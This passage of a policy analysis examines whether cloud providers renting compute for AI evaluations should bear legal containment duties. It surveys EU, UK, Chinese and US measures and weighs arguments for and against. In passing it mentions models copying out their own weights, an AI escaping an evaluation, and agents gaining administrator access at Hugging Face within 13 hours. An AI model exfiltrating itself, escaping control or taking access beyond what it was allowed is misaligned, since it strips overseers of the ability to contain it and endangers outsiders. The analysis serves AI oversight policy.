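The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean a company that develops an AI model or system, which can confuse people who work with cloud providers. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models normally apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A company doesn't take on these duties by renting out the machines, but a lab that rents them must still meet the security requirement, so it will need security commitments from its cloud provider.

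Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, a lab that has signed should send a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including one in which the model copies its own weights out. The lab may need the provider's records to write that report. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, but they signed as model developers.

Two other EU laws do bind cloud providers. The NIS2 Directive requires them to manage security risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident affecting their services. An AI's escape from an evaluation may not count as such an incident if it harms outsiders but leaves the provider's own service intact. The Digital Services Act comes closer to a safety duty, because it requires a hosting company, which can include a cloud provider, to promptly inform the police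 if it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store or send.

Britain has no general AI law. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations require larger cloud providers to secure their services and to report any incident with a substantial impact within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under similar rules. Neither the regulations nor the bill sets conditions for testing an AI model on rented machines.

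China's rules focus more on identity and content. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to check users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration, and to help the police and security services. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public and exempt organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public, so a closed evaluation would normally fall outside them. The measures don't give a company that only rents out chips a separate duty to contain its customers' models.

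| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds or would bind | Treatment of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification rule of 2024 | Apparently never finished | US cloud providers with foreign customers | Identity checks apply; no report unless the customer trains a model |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Operators of very large clusters | Covered only if the customer rents enough to train a leading model |
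| US export rule of November 2026 | In force | Chip suppliers and data centres outside the US | No exemption |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Depends on later rules | Left to BIS |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Operators of the largest commercial models | Incidents during structured testing don't count |
| Amodei's proposals | Not a bill | Leading labs | Required |
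| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | Mainly companies that develop or use AI | Required for the most capable models |
| EU and UK network-security rules | In force | Cloud providers | No special treatment |

### The case for and against a safety duty

The case for a legal duty starts from the four roles that Heim and colleagues propose for providers. A law would apply even to providers that never volunteer for these roles, and would protect careful providers from losing customers to careless competitors. Lieu similarly argues that the law should bind labs because AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, so somebody must be able to stop it.

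Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues the opposite in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also warns that companies might do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. He is writing about the government and the labs, but both points apply to providers. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face in under 13 hours, and an official order could easily take longer.

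The speed objection is a good reason not to make providers wait for an order before they act, but it isn't a reason against requiring them to have an emergency contact and a tested way to disconnect machines. The worry that a legal minimum could weaken providers' own standards is harder to assess, because few providers have published any standard for containing customers' models.

A duty to judge whether customers' work is dangerous would be much harder to justify. The provider would have to either inspect that work, which would expose test questions and rivals' models, or refuse any customer whose work sounded risky. Safety evaluators would be among the first to lose service, because they describe their tests honestly.

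The wording of a duty could also discourage the conversations that help with containment. If a provider becomes liable once it knows about a dangerous test, its lawyers may tell the engineers not to ask. In its export rule, BIS deals with this by treating a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. A safety law could instead protect a provider that accepts notice of a test, keeps the agreed records and disconnects the machines when the lab or evaluator asks. The provider would then be liable for failing to do those things, but not for failing to predict what the model would do.
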